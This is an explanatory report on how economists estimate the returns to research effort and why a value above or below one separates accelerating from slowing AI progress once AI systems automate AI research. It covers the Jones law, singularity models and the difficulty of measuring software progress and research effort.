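# Estimating the returns to AI research effort when the answer may lie on either side of one

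## What returns to research effort are and why they matter for AI

Economists define the returns to research effort, r, as the ratio of a technology's rate of improvement to the growth rate of the research behind it. If r is 0.5, a field whose research effort grows by 10 per cent a year can expect its technology to improve by about 5 per cent a year. The number first mattered to people who study long-run economic growth. It now also matters for AI because AI systems may take over the work of AI research, and r would then help determine whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner or later.

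Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy case in which AI researchers write "papers" and run on a fixed stock of computer chips. At first the chips can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, the two researchers need three months. If the halving after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce doubles each time.

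Now suppose the second halving takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time, the next halving takes a little over a month. Research gets harder in both versions, but the number of papers required grows faster than the workforce only in the first. The two would grow at the same rate if each halving needed exactly twice as many papers as the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first outcome "fizzle" and the second "foom", using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for them.

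### The Jones law of motion

The standard model uses two quantities, research effort and software efficiency. Research effort, I, is everything that goes into research, including people, AI systems that do people's work and, in some versions, the computing power used in experiments. Software efficiency, A, is the factor by which the computation needed for a given result has fallen since some starting date. For example, an OpenAI measurement cited by Eth and Davidson found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so A in 2019 was 44 relative to 2012. For large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that A doubles roughly every six months, with substantial uncertainty.

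The model itself is one equation, the Jones law of motion. In words: the percentage rate at which efficiency improves goes up with research effort, and goes down as efficiency gets higher. In symbols:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A. On the right, the constant θ (theta) sets the general pace of a field. Epoch AI points out in a note that θ doesn't change the kind of path the field follows, so only the two exponents matter here.

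λ (lambda) measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to more research effort at the same moment. Think of a family looking for lost keys in a small flat. A second person speeds up the search, though probably not twofold, since both of them will check the coat by the door. By the tenth person most of the searching is repetition. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work in much the same way, and economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 1 nothing goes to waste, and twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, twice the effort raises the rate by only 41 per cent (own arithmetic). With λ = 0, effort makes no difference at all.

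β (beta) measures how quickly further progress becomes harder as efficiency rises. The usual picture is fruit-picking. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), a magazine article whose own thesis is in its title, describes a small orchard where the picker first clears the lowest branches, then has to jump, climb or fetch a stepladder, and picks more slowly as a result. With β = 1, the same researchers manage only half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. With β = 0, the fruit never gets any higher.

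The sizes of the two effects have to be measured, and they vary by field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate them, cites two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. One found fairly strong losses from doing more research at the same time, and the other found that the growing stock of past ideas slows new ones only weakly.

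Neither exponent is enough to tell how a field will behave. Crowding makes each extra researcher less useful, depletion makes more researchers necessary, and the returns to research effort set one against the other:

r = λ/β

If effort and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, the left side of the law is constant. The right side must then be constant too, which requires I^λ to grow exactly as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. As long as growth is steady, r is therefore the percentage growth in efficiency that goes with one per cent growth in effort, which matches the plain description at the start.

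Eth and Davidson define their r a little differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research work to date doubles. The two definitions agree in steady growth (own arithmetic), because a total that has long grown at a constant rate grows as fast as the yearly additions to it.

### Where the number comes from

The law takes its name from the economist Charles Jones. Before him, the leading model was Paul Romer's of 1990, which in effect sets λ = 1 and β = 0. This makes the economy's growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and modified Romer's model to fit. Erdil and colleagues report that US research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948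 and 2014, a nearly thirtyfold rise (own arithmetic). Romer's model implies that productivity growth should have risen by the same factor, but it did not, and averaged 1.41 per cent a year.

Jones wrote about whole economies, so his A was total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists have since applied the same law to computer hardware, crops, medicine and software.

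The name "returns to research effort" and the best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that across industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, fell sharply. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, which came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

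For the US economy as a whole, they put β at about 3.1, which gives r = 1/3.1, or about 0.32, if λ is assumed to be 1. With this β, each time productivity doubles, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve falls to less than an eighth of what it was (own arithmetic). Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the same data without assuming λ = 1. They estimated r at about 0.25 and doubted that the data show much effect of research effort at all.

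Others dispute the interpretation of the evidence. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) work mainly from US agriculture, one of the leading cases in the original paper. They accept that researcher numbers have risen considerably relative to productivity growth, but reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find because, they argue, it depends on defining an idea so that a constant flow of ideas must produce constant percentage growth. If they are right, calling β "the difficulty of finding ideas" claims too much. But the observed gap between effort growth and productivity growth remains, and in steady growth r is only the ratio of those two rates.

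Applying 0.32 to AI would be a mistake. The figure is an average over an entire economy, and the software estimates that Epoch AI presents are all much higher.

### Human researchers and automated ones

While people do the research, r mainly affects the rate of growth in efficiency rather than the kind of growth. Effort grows for outside reasons, such as universities training more scientists, firms hiring them and the population rising. Efficiency growth settles at r times the growth rate of effort. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, an r of 0.32 gives long-run growth of about 1.3 per cent a year, and an r of 1.5 gives 6 per cent (own arithmetic). That difference becomes very large over a few decades, but growth is steady in both cases, with no abrupt change as r passes one.

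If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency declines towards zero whenever β is positive, even if r is 1.5 or 3, because the same number of people must find improvements that keep getting harder to find. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends only on things that economists usually take as given, such as the rate of population growth.

Automation removes the outside source. If AI systems do all of the research, then in the version that Epoch AI sets out, research effort equals the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems that run on it:

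I = c · A

Here c is computing power, which the model holds fixed. Doubling A now doubles the research workforce without any new hires or chips. Efficiency therefore affects its own growth rate in two ways. It raises the rate through λ by supplying more researchers, and lowers it through β because the remaining problems are harder. When λ is larger than β, r is above one and the growth rate keeps rising. When β is larger, growth slows down by itself. So r, which previously set the speed of steady growth, now determines whether growth is steady.

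The simple model holds c fixed, which may understate the case for acceleration, since AI companies might keep adding chips and effort would then grow faster than efficiency. But the model also assumes that research requires only thinking. Much of AI research consists of running experiments, which also need computing power, and Epoch AI warns that better software may do little to reduce the amount they need. To the extent that this is true, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

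### Reading an estimate of r

Researchers have to infer r from patchy records of effort and efficiency. They report each estimate with a statement of how far off it could be, and these statements are of two kinds.

A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers could rerun the same stretch of history and collect new data. Since they can't, statisticians often simulate the reruns. Erdil and colleagues use a method called the bootstrap, fitting their chess and US productivity models to a hundred artificial versions of the original data and measuring how much the estimates vary. A small standard error means that chance fluctuations in the data have little effect on the estimate, but the researchers may still have measured the wrong thing.

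A confidence interval expresses that scatter as a range. For a well-behaved estimate, the 95 per cent interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above. If the model is right, and many researchers each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value of r. This definition does not imply that r has a 95 per cent probability of lying in any particular interval.

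Giving a probability for r itself requires Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of r before looking at the data. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst then multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of seeing these data if that value were the true one, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These revised probabilities form the posterior distribution. It supports statements such as "r lies between these two numbers with 90 per cent probability", but only for someone who accepts both the model and the prior.

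To estimate the returns to research effort in image recognition, Erdil and colleagues started from a deliberately vague prior, with 90 per cent of its probability between 0.03 and 37.5. One observation, the average growth of efficiency over a decade, narrowed that range to between 0.82 and 2.42. They caution that a single observation cannot test whether the model fits.

Of the software fields in the 2024 survey, computer chess has the best data, with an estimated r of about 0.83 and a standard error of 0.15. The rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12 (own arithmetic), so the data are consistent with a return above or below one. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress, provided that AI research resembles improving a chess engine. A year later, Eth and Davidson, who knew of the chess figure but gave more weight to image recognition and language models,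 concluded that r is probably above one.

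## Why a return of one separates speeding up from slowing down

Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if the return is even slightly above one and slows down if it is even slightly below. One substitution in the Jones law shows why.

### Deriving the threshold

With c · A in place of I, the right side of the law becomes θ · A^(−β) · c^λ · A^λ, and the two powers of A combine:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

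Because θ and c are constant, the growth rate changes only through A^(λ−β). If A starts at 1 and g₀ is the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any later time is g₀ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is smaller than β, r is below one and the exponent λ − β is negative. Efficiency keeps rising, but each rise lowers the growth rate, so A eventually grows like a power of time (such as t squared or t to the tenth) instead of exponentially. If λ equals β, r is one, the exponent is zero and A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is larger than β, r is above one and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate.

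Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). When the return is below one, growth slows, which Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* as each round of progress yielding less than the next round requires.

The mathematician I. J. Good skipped this comparison in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that full automation isn't enough to cause one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

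When r is above one, the equation has a stranger consequence. Its solution is

A(t) = (1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t)^(−1/(λ−β))

and the bracket reaches zero, which makes A infinite, at the date

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) · g₀)

This is a finite-time singularity, which arises because each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. Infinitely many intervals that shrink in this way have a finite sum, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

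No real efficiency becomes infinite, so the date shows only that the model must fail by then. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and obtained a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They add that the population is still finite a month before that date.

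The threshold is less sensitive to modeling assumptions than the date of the blow-up. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. In their model, a blow-up is still certain when r is above one and impossible when r is one or less, but it has a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

The threshold of one depends on the rest of the set-up. Doubling A must double the automated workforce, so A has to measure how efficiently AI researchers run. Epoch AI warns that its image-recognition data measure training efficiency instead, so one is an inexact dividing line for them. The derivation also holds c fixed. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which research effort comes from capital that the economy itself accumulates. Growth then explodes once r + α exceeds one, where α is the exponent on capital in production. If α were a third,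 the dividing line would be an r of 0.67 (own arithmetic). Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input can instead raise the threshold.

### Ten doublings on either side of one

Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency starts at a growth rate that would double it every year if the rate stayed constant, so g₀ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 a year. The table shows what happens over ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase in efficiency, for three values of r (own arithmetic).

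| r | λ | λ − β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | half the starting rate | 14.4 years |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | unchanged | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | twice the starting rate | 7.2 years |

In the model, the field with r = 1.2 reaches infinity after 14.4 years, which is also when the field with r = 0.8 completes its tenth doubling. The first ten doublings at r = 1.2 take half of that time, and all the rest take the other half.

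Early on, though, the two fields look almost the same. The first doubling takes 12.4 months at r = 0.8 and 11.6 months at r = 1.2, and the first three take 3.3 years and 2.7 years. An analyst with three years of patchy efficiency data would struggle to tell the fields apart, even though growth keeps slowing in the first and ends in a singularity in the second.

Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to detect acceleration. This observer sees exactly when each improvement arrives and knows both the starting rate and the degree of acceleration to look for. By their formula, telling r = 1.2 from r = 1 in the example above, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, would take about 320 improvements if each raises efficiency by 1 per cent, and about 70 if each raises it by 10 per cent (own arithmetic). That is between four and five doublings of efficiency with the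 small improvements and nearly ten with the large ones. Real observers would need longer because they have only model releases and published papers to go on.

When r is close to one, the distinction matters much less in practice. With β still at 0.5, an r of 1.02 raises the growth rate by only 7 per cent over ten doublings, and an r of 0.98 lowers it by about as much. In the model, growth reaches a singularity after 144 years if r is 1.02 and never does if r is 0.98 (own arithmetic). Someone planning for the next decade could treat both as steady exponential growth.

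### What r says about direction and what it leaves out about pace

The exponent that governs the growth rate is λ − β, which equals β · (r − 1). Its sign, and therefore whether growth speeds up or slows down, depends on r, but the size of the effect also depends on β. With r = 1.2 and the same starting rate as before, the blow-up date is 14.4 years away if β = 0.5, 9 years away if β = 0.8, and 72 years away if β = 0.1. A higher r can even go with a later date. With r = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the date is 29 years away, compared with 14.4 years for r = 1.2 and β = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

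The starting rate matters just as much, and its effect is simpler. If efficiency initially doubles every six months, roughly what Eth and Davidson estimated for language models, everything in the example happens in half the time.

The pace of progress depends on r alone if it is measured against cumulative research, after deducting duplicated work, rather than against time. Tadepalli shows that each additional per cent of research then changes the growth rate by r − 1 per cent. At r = 1.2, every doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, whatever β is (own arithmetic). But forecasters need calendar dates, and to convert research into dates they need λ − β and g₀.

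Even g₀ can be misread, because "doubling time" has two meanings. It can describe the starting rate, as in the example above, or the time the first doubling actually takes, which is shorter when growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues show the difference with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from the supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The blow-up comes after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the starting rate, and after 19 months if it is the time the first doubling takes. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and a λ of 1.40 would in any case mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they duplicate one another's work.

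### Two quantities that share the name r

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the law for automated research as dA/dt = k · A^r. His r is the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. The Jones law gives the percentage growth of A, while Ord's equation gives the amount A rises per year. Converting the first to the second means multiplying by A, which adds the one to the exponent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the growth exponent γ and keeps r for λ/β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ for 1 − β, so the condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ > 1, provided AI labour can readily replace computing power in research.

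The growth exponent equals 1 + β · (r − 1), where r is the ratio, so it passes one exactly when the ratio does. The two are always equal if β is one. Otherwise they differ, sometimes by a lot. For the chess engine, Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392, so the ratio is about 0.83 and the growth exponent about 0.92. A reader who took 0.92 for the ratio would think chess was only half as far below the threshold as it is. For the whole US economy, with the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the ratio is 0.32 and the growth exponent is −1.1.

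| Quantity | Where it appears | Threshold | Chess engine | US economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | r in Erdil and colleagues | 1 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 + λ − β | r in Ord | 1 | 0.92 | −1.1 |
| λ − β | ε in Li and colleagues | 0 | −0.08 | −2.1 |

### Faster than exponential, but without a singularity

In the Jones model, growth that keeps accelerating always ends in a singularity. Ord argues that this is a by-product of using powers of A. He lets the yearly rise in efficiency be any function f(A). A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A), so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). A has a singularity if this integral is finite. Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but is never infinite on any date.

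His main example is f(A) = A · log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, so successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so efficiency grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially) without becoming infinite at any finite date. With a power such as A^1.1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, and the sum is finite.

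Ord suggests that research might follow such a rule if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He concedes that crowding or depletion could easily push a field out of this narrow zone. The argument would matter little if it rested on A · log A alone.

Ord gives more weight to the time each improvement takes. The Jones law treats feedback as instantaneous, but a better AI system has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can contribute to research. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can never fall below a week, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date, however large the improvements are.

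A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their infinite sum to be finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on have a finite sum, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. A must also grow without bound, but the gain per generation can stay the same or even shrink slowly. Ord takes an early example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers repeatedly doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next half a year, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

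Falling doubling times do not produce a singularity unless generation times also fall. If a new generation arrives every month and each improves on the last by a larger factor, the doubling time tends to zero, but the level of AI stays finite at every date. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite.

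Li and colleagues come to the same result with a different model, in which an improvement affects research only after a fixed delay. Any delay rules out a blow-up, but a return of one still separates speeding up from slowing down. With r above one, growth is still faster than exponential, and in the long run the number of doublings so far is multiplied by about r over each period equal in length to the delay (this report's own arithmetic from their formula).

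Ord considers how short a generation could get. He lists loops that take decades (inventing a new way to print chips), months (improving the main training run of a model) and seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model). The very fast loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and he expects them to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up from its human-driven rate to a much higher one, continue exponentially at that rate once generations can't get any shorter, and level off as AI systems approach some ceiling.

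This weakens the case for taking blow-up dates literally. It is a much weaker reason for reassurance, and Ord doesn't present it as one. Even if automation only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

He also cautions that the conclusion can depend on what A measures. Whether progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on the scale, because if A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The scale usually doesn't affect whether progress reaches infinity, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite harmlessly, as the average time between a system's failures does when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Ord puts the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in roughly this class. The time horizon is the length of task, measured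 by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. It could in principle become infinite while the system remained poor at everything outside the test.

### Why acceleration now need not last

A singularity is too demanding a standard, so Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration without requiring one. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises with the level of A when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, are held fixed. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

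Their test uses the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which is the percentage by which the yearly rise in A increases when A is 1 per cent higher. To find it, they trace every path along which efficiency affects its own improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. The simple model has two paths. The direct path, which includes the growing difficulty of research, contributes 1 − β. The other contributes λ, because 1 per cent more efficiency supplies 1 per cent more research effort, which raises progress by λ per cent. The total is 1 + λ − β, which is also the growth exponent. Acceleration requires this total to exceed one.

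This definition works even when λ and β change. The paths can run through AI capabilities, data or experiments, and their strengths can change, as they do in the models that Cunningham and colleagues calibrate on recent data. But the test applies only to a particular moment, so a total elasticity above one today means only that the growth rate is rising today.

Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change because research needs several inputs at once. As AI labour becomes plentiful, progress may depend increasingly on scarcer inputs, such as human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data, so further gains in AI capability would add less. Suppose the total elasticity starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 with each doubling of efficiency. Growth accelerates for ten doublings, peaks at 41 per cent above its starting rate, then slows to its starting rate by the twentieth doubling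 (own arithmetic). Someone measuring the elasticity during the first ten doublings would be right to report an acceleration but wrong to project a singularity from it.

A loop that is too weak while people still do much of the work may also strengthen as AI systems take over more tasks. Tadepalli accounts for both possibilities by defining a software intelligence explosion in the limit, where the growth rate must keep responding positively to A as A increases without end. This definition excludes temporary spurts, but it depends on a limit that nobody can observe.

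Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f(A), no finite record can confirm or rule out an explosion, because a weak stretch can be offset by a strong one later. He would still count an elasticity above one as evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one as evidence against it, while also tracking how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall. A published estimate of r rests on the assumption that λ and β were constant over the years it covers, and anyone who uses it as a forecast also assumes that they will stay the same when AI systems do the work.

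## Choosing measures of research effort and software progress

To estimate r, an analyst needs one series for software efficiency and another for research effort. Nobody observes either directly for AI, so analysts build them from substitutes such as benchmark scores and staff counts. The substitutes differ so much that the choice among them can put the estimate of r above or below one, even before accounting for statistical error.

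### Inferring software progress

Analysts usually treat software progress as the part of an improvement in performance that doesn't come from using more computing power. They start from a scaling law, a measured relationship between the computing power used to train an AI model and its performance. Suppose a new model uses ten times the computing power of an old one, but performs as well as the old methods would have with thirty times the old model's computing power. Better software accounts for the remaining factor of three.

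Cunningham and colleagues write this as C = A · T, where T is training compute and C is capability, measured as the computing power that the old methods would need to match it. A is therefore calculated as C/T, much as economists calculate total factor productivity as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Both are residuals, so they include everything the analyst left out. A may include better training data, tuning for particular benchmarks and errors in the estimates of computing power.

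Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews published estimates of software progress and describes two ways of making them. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify, so the line can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year.

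The other way is to fit a statistical model of computing power, capability and date to many AI models. This uses more data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model treats software as equally good at every company on any date, which he says is clearly false. He concedes that progress might be up to nine times slower once the analysis corrects for this, a point he credits to Parker Whitfill of METR.

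### From 1.5x to 10x a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a rate of 3x a year, meaning that the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. The estimate is now historical, since it covers 2012 to 2023. It applies only to pre-training, the first phase, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. With newer data, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

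Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5x. (Ho's review lists the same study at 3x.) Their figure comes from a model in which experimental compute is the only input to research. They call this assumption contestable, and it rules out runaway software progress. Any estimate of r that uses their 3.5x also relies on this assumption.

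Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, quotes a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3x based on open models and falling hardware prices.

Ho now thinks all of these estimates are too low. His best guess is 10x a year when post-training is included, and he gives an 80 per cent probability that the figure is between 2x and 50x, though he says his guess could change from one day to the next. Post-training, the later phase in which companies teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, has become more important since 2023.

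The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16x to 60x per year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Part of that fall can come from distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly it can move ahead.

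### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures treat A as a single multiplier that applies to small and large training runs alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power each reduced version needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that Transformers replaced), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

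Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that they couldn't test brought the total to about 76. The corresponding figure from Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023 is 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this gap to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early Transformer reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360, or 2.1x a year.

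Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the frontier. By my arithmetic, the lower figure is consistent with a total of just under 100x over eleven years. The higher figure is somewhat above what Gundlach and colleagues themselves report.

I would not lean hard on the factor of 352.

Ho objects that the figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 arithmetic operations, and the runs of 2023 used about 10^22. There is also evidence of faster progress on a fixed and fairly modest target. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5x a year (own arithmetic).

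The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. Efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plainer Transformer, because the advantage over it stays at a factor of two. If research effort triples every year, r is 0.44 with the LSTM baseline and 0 with the plainer Transformer (own arithmetic).

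This matters for automated research, where the question is what happens when the stock of chips stays fixed. If much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, then dividing it by the growth in research effort counts gains from buying chips as gains from research, which makes the estimate of r too high. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so capability cannot exceed T² when T is fixed.

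They also reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because the companies expected to have large runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different improvements, as academic groups already do to some extent. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, so scale alone can't explain the rise.

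### Better data

Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for that year. Beren Millidge gives the strongest version of this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), where he argues that companies have improved the data their models learn from more than how the models learn. Early language models trained on largely unfiltered web pages, while recent ones train on heavily processed text, much of it written by other models for the tasks that companies care about. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI companies. He concedes that these companies spend much less on labelling than on computing power, and that he doesn't have the data to say how fast the labelling budget is growing.

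Filtering web text can't account for much software progress by itself. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. Synthetic data and distillation could account for more, but Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast progress.

If Millidge is even partly right, the effort series also needs to include people who write and grade training examples, because their work counts as research for the purpose of estimating r. Most staff counts leave them out. Omitting them makes the estimate of r too high if their numbers grew faster than the rest of research effort, and too low if they grew more slowly.

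### Measuring research effort

Headcount is the simplest measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew 2x to 3x a year between 2022 and 2025, but those totals include salespeople and lawyers.

Erdil and colleagues instead measure research effort by counting authors. For image recognition, they counted everyone with a paper that the scholarly database OpenAlex tags as both computer vision and deep learning. Their figures imply that this group nearly doubled every year (my calculation). Counting authors includes university research but misses research that companies don't publish.

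An analyst also has to decide which researchers to count. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues say it is defensible to count either only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Narrow groups tend to grow faster because they start small. Suppose a few companies go from 50 researchers to 450 in two years, while their whole field goes from 10,000 to 22,500. If efficiency triples each year, the narrow count gives an r of 1.0 and the broad count gives 2.7 (own arithmetic with invented figures).

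A measure of research effort should cover the people whose work produced the gains, but sometimes nobody can construct one. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but gave up because the improvements came from generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't build a research series that covered all of them.

Spending covers people and machines in one figure, but to get growth in real effort, the analyst has to subtract growth in the prices of what the money buys. No standard price index fits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Suppose spending triples each year, with half going on computing power that gets 30 per cent cheaper annually and half on wages that rise by 10 per cent. Real effort grows by a factor of 3.4 a year after adjusting for both prices, but by 2.7 after adjusting for wages alone,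 as Bloom and colleagues did for the US economy. If efficiency also triples each year, r is 0.89 with the first adjustment and 1.1 with the second (own arithmetic with invented figures).

Experimental compute deserves a series of its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of released models, and the other 90 per cent on experiments and other runs. To combine it with staff, they weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending:

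g_I = S₁ · g₁ + S₂ · g₂ + …

Here g_I is the growth rate of effort, and S is, for each input, the fraction of total research spending that goes to it. These fractions serve as weights because a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from each. Then 1 per cent more of an input raises total effort by S per cent. The weights will reflect any mistakes the company makes about how much each input helps.

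According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. If experimental compute has grown as fast as that capacity and accounts for the other two thirds of spending, effort grows roughly 2.8x a year if staff numbers double annually and 3.2x if they triple. With efficiency tripling each year, r is about 1.07 in the first case and 0.95 in the second (own arithmetic). The uncertainty about staff numbers is therefore enough to move r from above one to below it.

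### How the growth-ratio estimate responds

The table holds effort growth at 3x a year and varies only the rate of progress. Each r is the logarithm of the yearly progress multiple divided by the logarithm of 3 (our calculation).

| Progress per year | Basis | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.37 |
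| 2.5x | The same, frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 |
| 10x | Ho, all training | 2.1 |

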